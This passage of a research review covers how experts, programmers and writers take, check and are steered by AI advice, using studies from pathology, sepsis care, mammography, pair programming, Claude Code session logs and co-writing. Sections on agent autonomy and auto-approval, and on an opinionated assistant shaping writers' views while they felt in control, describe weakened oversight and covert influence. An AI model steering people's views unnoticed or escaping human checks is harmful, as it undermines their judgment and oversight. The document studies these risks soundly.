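Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a numerical task that resembles estimating how many beds a hospital needs. The experts did this first alone and then with an AI's estimate, with a ten-second time limit for half of the images.

The average weight of advice was 0.51 on the version of the measure that considers only distances. It was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less, while those who felt more confident working with it relied on it more.

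With the AI, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But one DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so in practice it often matters most whether an estimate reaches that threshold. In 67 of their 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved an estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 correct answers with wrong ones, so they did slightly more harm than good even though the AI made estimates more accurate on average.

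Experts abandoned 19 correct answers with the time limit and 19 without it. But the time limit made the resulting estimates worse, raising their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points.

These figures don't compare the two orders of work, because everyone saw the AI's estimate in the second round before answering. They may also overstate the AI's influence, because an expert's second look and the AI's estimate are both based on the same image and would tend to agree somewhat anyway.

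### Who is responsible for a mistake

The order of work might matter less than the consequences people expect if they are wrong. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, kept the order the same and varied how responsibility was allocated. Ninety-six physicians in China diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam. They gave a diagnosis for each case, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if the two differed.

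Before starting, three of the four groups read a statement about who would be accountable. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The third read that responsibility depended on the situation, and the software reminded these physicians of it when they disagreed with the AI.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0–1) |
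|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 50% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 72% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they had full responsibility made no reliable difference. This matters for surge planning, where a board that signs a list of assurance statements accepts responsibility for the whole plan in a similarly general way. Physicians who received reminders when they disagreed with the AI did clearly better than those given no statement about responsibility. Telling physicians that responsibility was shared equally made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. It may also have lowered their accuracy, but the evidence for that is weaker.

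The shared-responsibility group and the reminder group revised their answers about equally often, yet finished 22 points apart. How often people change their answers is therefore a poor measure of how well they use advice. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have made physicians less careful, though they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

Their main results also don't separate the cases in which GPT-5.2 was right from those in which it was wrong, so they don't show whether the reminders helped physicians catch the AI's errors or just made them more willing to accept good advice. Only the first would be evidence of better oversight. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had 24 physicians, and people may stop noticing a reminder that appears every day.

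### Forcing a first answer or withholding the recommendation

Designers have tried several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Le and colleagues describe four such designs from earlier research, known as cognitive forcing:

- The AI's answer appears only if the person asks for it.
- The person must answer first, and can then see the AI's answer and revise.
- The AI's answer appears after a 30-second wait.
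- The person sees the AI's explanation but not its answer.

They all aim to reduce overreliance, but only the second records an independent judgment. During a 30-second wait, people may or may not think about the case. Someone who is confidently wrong may never ask for the AI's answer, and an explanation can influence people before they have formed their own view.

Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, in which some people saw evidence but no recommendation, tested an approach that the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI. The person chooses a possible answer, and the AI calculates a weight for each piece of evidence for or against it:

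weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the answer is right / probability of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose a sign appears in 60% of patients who have an infection and 15% of those who don't. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm gives the sign a weight of +2 in favor of infection. A second sign appears in 20% of infected patients and 40% of the others, so its ratio is one half and its weight is −1. If the signs are independent, the weights add up to +1, which doubles the odds of infection. A patient's chance of infection would then rise from one in five to one in three. The AI could show the doctor both weights and leave the conclusion to her, and she could ignore a sign that she knew had another cause.

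Evaluative AI reduced overreliance in the house-price experiment, but it is hard to apply to a surge plan. No reliable figures exist for how often each kind of evidence appears before a home-care scheme succeeds, and the AI can weigh only the options that someone has listed.

Vaguer advice doesn't always leave experts with better judgment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of advice on 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians chose the next four hours of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which probably makes this the closest of these trials to planning. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which five experts had rated beforehand without seeing the AI's advice.

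The AI found the 100 most similar situations in past patients' records and favoured the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. It was not a language model. Judged on 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better than what doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The experiment used only complex cases, so the physicians often received poor advice.

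| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Two or three options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

Physicians made reliably better choices when they saw a single recommendation than when they saw a list of options to avoid. The single recommendation's advantage over no advice could be due to chance. The recommendations were often poor, but physicians who saw them did far better than they would have by following them.

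They copied the recommendation to some extent, choosing the recommended treatment in 27% of cases, whereas physicians without AI chose it in 8%. They were about as likely to copy poor advice as good. But when the advice was poor, they often seem to have chosen a treatment one step away from it, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs. Those neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be top-rated than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient, while lists of options took effort to interpret. One physician wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." This explanation is tentative, since only seven participants mentioned thinking harder because of the AI.

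This is evidence that a definite proposal from an AI doesn't always narrow an expert's thinking. But the physicians could see the full list of treatments, so the AI couldn't hide an option by leaving it out, as a surge plan does when it omits home care. The experiment also didn't vary whether the physicians chose before or after seeing the AI's proposal, so it doesn't show whether writing down a choice first would have helped or hurt their decisions.

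### What people lose by committing first

A safeguard that makes people reject more bad advice usually makes them reject more good advice too. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found this in *Does More Advice Help?*, where members of the public judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's answer, people accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI but also rejected more correct ones, and their accuracy did not reliably change. The results were the same whether the second opinion was said to come from other people or from another AI.

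In another experiment, people could request a second opinion. People who requested one relied less on wrong AI answers without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

The published figures allow an estimate of the size of the loss among the veterinary radiologists. A finding is either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The human-first group's final answers differed from the AI's on about 11% of findings and were about 4 percentage points less accurate. Therefore, only the AI was right on about 7.5% of all findings and only the radiologists on about 3.5%, which means the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. Yet when the AI disagreed with their first answers, these radiologists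 changed their minds only about 5% of the time.

In the remaining third of the disagreements, a person had noticed a mistake by the AI, though anyone who wanted only the most accurate X-ray reports would still call that resistance stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues suggest requiring written reasons, or a second radiologist, when someone strongly disagrees with the AI on a critical finding. Such a rule would let people keep their first answers without making those answers final. Everett and colleagues' trial also shows that committing first need not make people this resistant, at least when the AI explains itself and people have to reconsider each answer.

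### A warning that waits for the radiologist

The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women who had routine breast screening at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists normally read each woman's images independently. In PRAIM, they could use AI software from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

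The software has a "safety net" for the images that its AI rates most suspicious. It shows no warning while the radiologist reads them. If the radiologist judges them unsuspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. The AI has by then analysed the images without access to the radiologist's answer, so the two judgments are independent, which they were not in Everett and colleagues' human-first order.

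Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 warnings. The study counts these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 without AI, and slightly fewer women in the AI group had to return for further tests. More than half of the additional cancers were at an early stage, confined to the milk ducts, and some of those might never have caused harm.

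PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this, and their result held up under several other methods, but random assignment would have made it more secure. The study also can't show how much of the benefit comes from holding the warnings until the radiologist has answered, because no group received the same warnings at the start.

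The software is also AI-first in that it labels the least suspicious images "normal" before anyone reads them. It did this for 59% of the women in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those images, about half as long as on images with no label or warning, and still found 20 cancers in them. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may work partly by making radiologists less likely to question the AI, which reduces false alarms but could also lead them to overlook a cancer that the AI has missed.

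A planning assistant could follow the safety-net pattern without the labels. It would list risks and options from the same information the team had, keep the list hidden until the team finished its plan, and then raise only serious omissions. The team would still have to decide which warnings to accept. In the study, radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and finding out how many of those women had cancer would take two or three years of follow-up.

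## Studies of programmers paired with an AI

In the expert trials, people usually answered each case once or twice and moved on. Programmers work with an AI for minutes or hours, and the lead can pass between them many times within one task. Programming is also more like planning than reading an X-ray is, because someone has to choose a design before building it. In most of these studies, though, an assignment had already set the goal, whereas leading a surge plan includes setting it.

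### Why human pairs swap roles

In one experiment that Ma and colleagues cite, pairs of human programmers finished 29% sooner than programmers working alone, but used 42% more working hours in total. In another experiment, pairs left fewer defects in complex code but not in simple code.

Pairs also have a free-rider problem, in which one partner leaves nearly all the work to the other. This can make pairs less satisfied and reduce how much they learn. Teachers therefore recommend that the driver, who types, and the navigator, who reviews, swap roles regularly, which also gives the driver a rest.

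It is less clear that the roles themselves make pairs successful. Freudenberg and colleagues, whose work Ma and colleagues review, found that drivers and navigators thought at similar levels of abstraction. The researchers credited pairs' success to constant talk at an intermediate level of detail. If they are right, swapping roles may help mainly by keeping both partners in the conversation.

People can also type code without thinking much about it. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) quotes people who had worked in human pairs. One used the words "turned my mind off" to describe following a partner's directions, while another felt like a leader as the navigator.

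The reasons for swapping roles change when one partner is an AI. The AI doesn't need a rest from typing. Only the person can free ride, and the AI won't complain about doing all the work, as a colleague eventually would. Someone who navigates can approve whatever the AI writes, and someone who drives can type in whatever it suggests, so swapping might not make the person think any more.

Programmers seem to spend about as much time communicating with an AI as with a colleague. Human pairs spend about a third of their time mainly on communication. In a study of Copilot that Ma and colleagues cite, programmers spent 22% of their time thinking about and checking its suggestions and 12% writing requests, which is also about a third. But when a programmer checks a suggestion alone, nobody else hears their reasoning, so nobody can object to it.

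### Accepting suggestions from Copilot and from a colleague

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter et al., 2025) compared how 19 students picked up knowledge while programming. Twelve worked in pairs, and seven worked alone with an early version of Copilot that had no chat window. The researchers divided the sessions into episodes in which knowledge could pass from one partner to the other. With Copilot, 28% of the episodes ended with the programmer trusting a suggestion without examining it, compared with 12% in the human pairs.

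The comparison is small, and it used a version of Copilot that could only offer more code. Programmers can ask a colleague or a newer AI tool to explain a suggestion they doubt. They may have scrutinized Copilot's suggestions less partly because they couldn't discuss them with it. The percentages also don't show how much of the trust was overreliance, since that depends on how often the accepted suggestions were wrong.

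Other comparisons of human and AI partners give mixed results. Julie Smith's *Pair Programming with AI* (2026) systematically reviewed ten education studies, mostly at universities, with 532 participants in total. Some found better programming or more engagement with an AI partner, while others found no difference in learning, or less engagement and a weaker sense of working with someone. The largest study, by Fan and colleagues, included 234 students learning Java. Those paired with an AI did best on the programming tasks, but those paired with another student had a stronger sense of collaboration.

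In one of the smaller studies in the review, 12 students were more productive when they had a plan before they consulted ChatGPT, because they could ask better questions and tell right answers from wrong ones. The study was observational, so the students who planned may have been stronger programmers. Smith lists no comparison between students who drove and students who navigated.

### Adding a second person

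In *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?* (2025), Lyu, Sun and colleagues followed 39 students through a web development course at an American university in autumn 2024. The students completed six graded assignments in class: two in human pairs (sometimes threes) without AI, two in human pairs with AI, and two alone with AI, in random order. The AI tools were Copilot and OpenAI's chat models. Software graded the programs by running them.

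The median score was 60 for pairs of students with AI, 47 for pairs without it and 33 for students alone with AI. Only the difference between 60 and 33 was statistically reliable. The top scores went to two students working together with AI, but Smith's review attributes them to "student-AI pairs", which could suggest that the human partner was unnecessary.

Even the reliable difference should be interpreted cautiously. A pair puts in twice as much human time as one student, so a higher score is not surprising. The statistical test also assumed the scores came from different people, although every student worked in all three arrangements. No one did these six assignments alone without AI, so we can't tell from the scores whether the AI helped the students who had no partner.

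Over the semester, students became more convinced that AI tools were good at programming and gave high-quality answers, but no more convinced that the tools helped them develop their own skills. They mostly asked the AI about syntax and basic concepts, and went to their partners to exchange ideas. If planners did the same, the AI would have little influence on the options. But these students were working on set assignments, so they had little reason to ask it for a goal or a strategy.

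The driver and navigator roles also changed once both partners had AI tools. In one pair, a student used Copilot to write the code while the partner asked a chatbot questions. The student with Copilot described the job as reviewing Copilot's code and running the tests, which is closer to navigating than to driving. Another student found it harder to cooperate because each conversation with the AI was individual and needed an immediate response.

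Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, tested whether it matters if partners share their conversation with the AI. They recruited 20 computer science students in ten pairs who already knew each other. Each student spent 17 minutes on a problem in each of three arrangements: alone with an AI, with a partner and one shared AI, and with a partner while each had a private AI. The researchers varied the order. Only one partner could edit the code at a time, but they could swap whenever they liked. The researchers instructed the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to give hints and not reveal full solutions too early. It also offered help unasked after five seconds of silence.

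| Result | Alone with AI | Pair with a shared AI | Pair with private AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code taken entirely from the AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| AI suggestions that people used, discussed or followed up | 83% | 67% | 45% |
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions before applying them (1–7) | 2.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Found the AI disruptive (1–7) | 6.0 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Subtasks completed, out of three | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

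The first row shows a striking drop in AI-written code, but its percentages are estimates from a statistical model for a typical case, not simple averages. One pair took 56% of its code from the AI. With only ten pairs, that pair alone would bring the simple average to 5.6% or more in at least one of the paired arrangements. The two students in that pair hardly talked to each other, and one said they used the AI out of habit. The estimate for people working alone is also very imprecise, with a plausible range of 4% to 67%.

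Daryanto and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to accountability. Several students said they didn't want a partner to see them copying code they didn't understand. But this doesn't fit well with the results for partnered students who each had a private AI. They felt no more responsible than students working alone, yet took as little code from the AI as pairs who shared one. A simpler possibility is that people with a partner have someone else to ask. Requests for information made up 35% of what students said when they were alone with the AI, and 12% to 14% when they had a partner.

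Students also explained the reasoning behind their proposals in 5% of their remarks when they shared an AI with a partner and in 3% when each partner had a private one, but never when they worked alone. Suggestions of an overall strategy made up 4% to 5% of remarks in every arrangement, but sessions with a partner contained about four times as many remarks, and so more spoken strategies. This doesn't prove that pairs considered more designs, because someone working alone may well consider a strategy without saying it aloud, but it is one of the few results in these studies that concern the range of options.

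Adding a second person as a safeguard takes a lot of extra labor. The number of completed subtasks did not differ reliably between the arrangements, so two students working separately would have completed more than twice as many between them. A partner who shares the AI's screen is not an independent check, because both people see the same suggestion at the same time. Two surge planners reading one AI draft might question it more than either would alone, but both could miss home care. The researchers planted no errors, so the small share of AI code doesn't show that pairs were better at catching the AI's mistakes.

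### Explaining code written with AI

To oversee a program or a plan, people need to understand what they are approving. *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 2026) tested how well people could answer questions about code they had finished minutes earlier. The 69 participants, in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each worked on two tasks, such as writing a program to manage a gift list or adding features to a simple game, with up to 75 minutes per task. They could use Copilot, ChatGPT or any other AI for one task and none for the other, in random order.

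After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about each participant's code. Some were about where the code did a particular thing, and others were about why the participant had chosen an approach or what would happen if something changed. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code but not use AI or the internet. The researchers discarded poor questions and graded the answers themselves, without knowing whether the participant had used AI.

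| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed (median, out of 100) | 35 | 84 |
| Questions answered correctly (median) | 100% | 87.5% |
| Questions answered correctly on the master's students' test-writing task (average) | 93% | 55% |
| Switches between files while answering (median) | 26 | 44 |

The loss was probably smaller than the medians suggest. After adjusting for the task, experience and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 11. The biggest loss came when master's students wrote a set of tests for an existing program. The AI also helped most on that task, roughly doubling how much of it students completed. But only 12 students did it, some with AI and some without, so the exact gap is uncertain.

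A small loss of understanding matters more when the AI also makes the program larger. Suppose someone can explain 90% of what they build without AI and 84% of what they build with it. At the median completion scores, the part they can explain more than doubles, from about 32 points to 71, but the part they can't explain almost quadruples, from 3.5 points to 13. A manager who wants a working program may be happy with that, but a reviewer looking for one dangerous line has much more unfamiliar code to search.

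The evidence is weaker for experienced people. Among professionals and researchers alone, the estimated effect was about the same size, but there were so few participants that it could easily have been chance. The experimenters also didn't record how people used the AI, so they can't distinguish those who chose a design and had the AI write it from those who accepted the AI's design. This matters for surge planning because a team could explain every option it chose but struggle with the staffing figures an AI had filled in, or the reverse. The participants also used AI assistants rather than the newer coding agents, which can write and test a whole program with little help.

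### Giving the person the lead

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing who should lead. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. Across 20 experiments with 737 people, the task was to reproduce a picture of an animal using code that draws images. In each round, an instructor compared the target picture with the best attempt so far and said what to change. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the new code, and a selector chose whether to keep the new version or go back to the previous one.

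In the main comparison, either people or GPT-5 filled both the instructor and selector roles for 15 rounds. After the first round, independent human raters saw almost no difference between the two groups' pictures. By the last, the human-led pictures had improved and the AI-led ones had got worse, and raters judged the human-led ones much closer to the target (d = 1.49). People's instructions averaged about 18 words, compared with 755 for GPT-5, but limiting GPT-5 to 30 words or fewer didn't help.

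When the researchers randomly assigned some rounds to people and others to GPT-5, the results were worse the more rounds GPT-5 led. Results were best when people wrote the instructions and the AI chose between versions. The AI's success at choosing is surprising, because GPT-5 rated the pictures much higher than people did, and overall its ratings did not distinguish the human-led pictures from the AI-led ones. Choosing the better of two successive versions may be easier than judging how good a picture is.

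This is good evidence that who gives the directions can change the result, but we can't learn much from it about what leading does to the person. The target was fixed and visible, so nobody had to set a goal or choose between designs. The human advantage may also have come more from eyesight than from leadership, since people can see at once that a giraffe's neck is wrong. A hospital planner can't tell at a glance that a surge plan lacks home care.

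### An experiment on driving and navigating

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to drive or navigate with a coding agent. *AgentForge* (2026) describes a similar study, in which 37 students practised being the planner, author, reviewer or tester in a team of AI agents. But they could take the roles in any order and most tried all four, so the study didn't test one role against another. It is therefore unknown whether swapping roles with an AI keeps people thinking.

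A direct test would need at least three groups with the same total time. In the first, the person would choose the design and review the work while the agent wrote the code. In the second, the agent would propose the design and review the work while the person wrote the code. In the third, they would swap roles about every 15 minutes. Speed and whether the code passes its tests would be poor measures of the person's contribution, because a capable agent can often pass those tests with the first design proposed.

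The main measure should be how many different designs the person seriously considered. Researchers could count a design if it would change the program's structure and the person gave a reason for choosing or rejecting it. They would also need to note whether the person or the agent raised each design first, because otherwise an inattentive programmer would look thorough when the agent had listed five designs.

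Counting designs is difficult because people don't say everything they think, and asking them to think aloud may make them consider more than they normally would. The researchers could add a measure that doesn't depend on talk. For example, they could introduce a new requirement halfway through that is easy to meet with one design and hard to meet with the one the agent usually proposes. They could also plant a design fault that passes all the tests, and afterwards ask people to explain their choices, as Martin-Lopez and colleagues did.

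Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most of those on pair programming. Suppose navigators consider an average of 2 designs and drivers 1.5, and individuals typically differ from their group's average by 1.2. The researchers would then need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they studied surge planners instead of programmers, the new requirement could be a sudden ward closure, and they could check which teams had already listed another option.

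## Session records of who sets the direction

Experimenters can decide who leads, but most people who work with an AI settle that as they go. Companies that run AI assistants have records of millions of these sessions, and researchers have started using them to estimate who leads. The records cover real work on a scale that no experiment can match, but they contain only what people and the AI typed or did, so they miss ideas that people had but didn't write down.

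### Counting decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The agent can work for some time after each instruction. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

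These percentages come from a classifier, a language model given instructions for sorting sessions. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, and no researcher read individual transcripts. It classed a decision as planning if the decision settled what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished, and as execution if it settled matters such as which files to change or which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave every session two percentages.

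If a hospital team used such an agent for a surge plan, choosing to open a discharge lounge would be planning, and choosing a formula for the staffing spreadsheet would be execution. A percentage like this doesn't distinguish major decisions from minor ones. For example, if the team makes seven of the ten planning decisions, including the dates, the wards and the names of the alert levels, it scores 70%. But if one of the AI's three decisions is to treat the problem as a shortage of beds, the AI has shaped much of what the team decided.

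Anthropic also counted how many actions, such as reading a file or running a command, Claude took after each instruction.

| Kind of session | Claude's actions per instruction |
|---|---|
| All sessions | About 10 |
| User made over 80% of execution decisions | About 8 |
| Claude made over 80% of planning decisions | About 16 |
| Novice user | About 5 |
| Expert user | About 12 |

The classifier rated people's expertise at the particular task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed can therefore count as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce.

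Much of the gap between novices and experts seems to reflect the work they chose. The raw figures for actions per instruction differ by 140%. When Anthropic compared similar tasks and users, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per instruction, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert.

An expert who gets more work out of each instruction may still be leading. A ward manager who specifies the staffing ratios, the triggers for opening beds and the exceptions can leave an agent to work for longer than a newcomer who types "write a winter plan", and she has decided far more of the plan herself. But the data can't independently establish this, because the classifier treated precise directions as a sign of expertise.

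The same problem affects the finding that more expert users succeed more often, because a Claude model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

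Anthropic is also studying its own product, and it benefits commercially from a finding that customers stay in charge. It did check some of the classifier's labels against automatic records. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. But such records can't show who had an idea, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. The 70% figure also leaves out automated uses of Claude Code, which make up a substantial share of activity, so it covers only sessions in which a person was there to make decisions.

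### How long agents run before someone steps in

An earlier report, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. These longest turns then became somewhat shorter.

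By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic infers that people stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. This is plausible, but anyone who reaches 750 sessions within five months is an unusually heavy user and may have worked that way from the beginning. The rates also don't show whether either habit catches errors. People made 32% of interruptions to correct Claude or supply technical information, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% changed the requirements, which is the clearest case of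 a person resetting the goal.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, and a classifier could reasonably count it as the user's, even though the AI wrote all the options.

### Tracing ideas from suggestions into essays

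In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in people's writing. They used records of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society; 829 had an AI assistant and 462 did not. They also recruited 19 new people for a similar task, then replayed each session with the writer, pausing at each AI suggestion to ask what the writer had been thinking.

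To trace ideas, the researchers had one language model propose topics for a sample of the sentences, then grouped these into 20, such as mental health, addiction and staying in touch with family. Another model split people's writing and the AI's suggestions into short segments and assigned them to topics. Because the records included every keystroke, the researchers could separate the text people had accepted from the text they had typed, and check whether someone who saw a suggestion on a topic also wrote about it in their own words.

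Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in text people had typed themselves by 1.65. If 20% of people would otherwise have written about addiction, seeing a suggestion about it would raise that share to about 50% for any text and 29% for self-written text. Counting accepted sentences would miss the increase in self-written text.

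Some of this correlation probably arises because people's writing influenced the suggestions they saw. The assistant continued whatever the person was writing, so someone who had already begun on addiction was more likely to see a suggestion about it. Random assignment provides stronger evidence that the assistant influenced what people wrote. People given an assistant that was critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, while those given a favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Their existing interests can't explain the difference, because they hadn't chosen their assistant. The evidence that the assistant also influenced the text people wrote themselves is weaker, because it depends more on the correlation.

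The interviewees described what Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing. A suggestion drew their attention away from their own half-formed idea. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier than thinking of something new, and if they accepted it, they adapted it with their own phrasing and experiences. One participant recalled, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because reading and judging suggestions took time.

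Writers could edit or reject the AI's suggestions and still work within its framing. One accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" but deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Another disliked the favourable suggestions and argued against them, so the AI still chose the topics. In a session record, both the deletion and the rejection look like signs of independence.

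The interviewees generally felt in full control because they could reject or change anything. They did have that power, but they could not control which ideas they saw. One said the AI had not influenced them, since they had turned down some of its suggestions. Others noticed a change when they watched the replay. One of these writers had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is.

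Both the original sessions and the interviews used a deliberately opinionated assistant based on GPT-3, so an ordinary assistant might have less influence. Bhat and colleagues caution that their strongest conclusions apply to opinionated assistants.

### A measure that separates choosing from suggesting

A decision can appear in a session log as the person's because they stated it, even though the AI first raised the option. Crediting whoever mentioned the option first can overstate the AI's influence, because the person might have thought of it anyway.

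A better measure would compare what people choose with and without the suggestion. Suppose researchers give 100 hospital teams an assistant that suggests home care, and 60 of the teams include it in their plans. They give another 100 teams, assigned at random, the same assistant with that suggestion removed, and 35 include home care. The difference of 25 is the number of plans that include home care because of the suggestion, assuming that it never put a team off the idea. The researchers also examine the logs of the 60 plans, with these invented results:

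| Basis for giving credit | Credit to the team | Credit to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who stated the decision | 50 plans | 10 plans |
| Who raised the option first | 15 plans | 45 plans |
| Whether the plan would have included it without the suggestion | 35 plans | 25 plans |

Crediting whoever stated the decision understates the AI's influence, while crediting whoever raised the option first overstates it, because 20 of the 45 teams that heard the idea from the AI would have included home care anyway. The researchers could also ask each team whether the AI had affected its choice. They could then compare the answers with the difference of 25 to measure the gap between how much control the teams felt they had and how much the AI actually influenced them.

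Hospitals can't easily withhold the AI's suggestions at random during real planning. They could instead have the team save a list of options before opening the AI, and keep a record of everything the AI proposes, including what the team rejects. This would somewhat overstate the AI's influence, since people also think of new options as they work, but it would identify the options that were certainly the team's own. It would also show when an option a colleague had listed, such as home care, dropped out of the conversation without anyone deciding against it, which no classifier could detect from the transcript alone.

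Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people do two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers then compared every answer with the AI's suggestion for that task, even when the writer had not seen it. The answers written without the suggestion provided a baseline for overlap, since two people writing about the same story will use many of the same words anyway.

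On the analytical task, the AI gave a complete answer. The share of distinct words that people's texts had in common with that answer was 12.8% among those who had seen it and 10.4% among those who hadn't. On the creative task, where the AI gave only bullet points, the overlap was nearly the same in both groups. Yet more people said they had used the AI's suggestion on the creative task (22) than on the analytical one (15), although about equal numbers had seen a suggestion on each.

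The bullet points may have given people ideas without supplying much wording to copy. If so, measures of text similarity would miss some of the influence that matters most in planning. For example, an AI that proposes five headings for a surge plan could determine the plan's contents even if almost none of the AI's wording remains. The study was small and exploratory, but 28 of the 47 people said they would have answered differently without the suggestion, which suggests that people sometimes notice the influence.

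### Who follows whom in a shared story

Another way to measure influence is to estimate how much each contribution affects the next one. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) did this with 87 stories, each written by one person and one AI. The partners alternated for ten turns each, adding about 25 to 30 words at a time. A separate language model estimated how predictable each turn was from the story so far, and how much that turn helped to predict the next one.

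When people and an AI took turns writing a story, the people's turns were less predictable than the AI's, and the turns that followed drew on them more. Fundal and Bizzoni concluded that people drove the story while the AI elaborated on it. But the person always went first, and the study included no stories by two people, so it couldn't show whether the pattern was specific to working with an AI.

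In *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026) compared 97 human-AI stories from the same project with two added sets, 36 stories by pairs of people and 80 by pairs of AIs. They measured uptake, which is how much better a model could predict a turn when given the turn just before it as well as the rest of the story. Uptake is high if, for example, one partner introduces a dragon and the other writes about it.

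| Turn written by | Uptake when a person replied | Uptake when an AI replied |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 17% | 30% |
| AI | 12% | 38% |

In the mixed pairs, the AI took up people's turns much more than people took up the AI's (30% against 12%). The rest of the table suggests that much of this gap comes from the AI's tendency to follow whatever precedes it, rather than from human leadership. AIs took up other AIs' turns even more than they took up people's. People took up an AI's turns less than another person's, but the difference was only 5 percentage points, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

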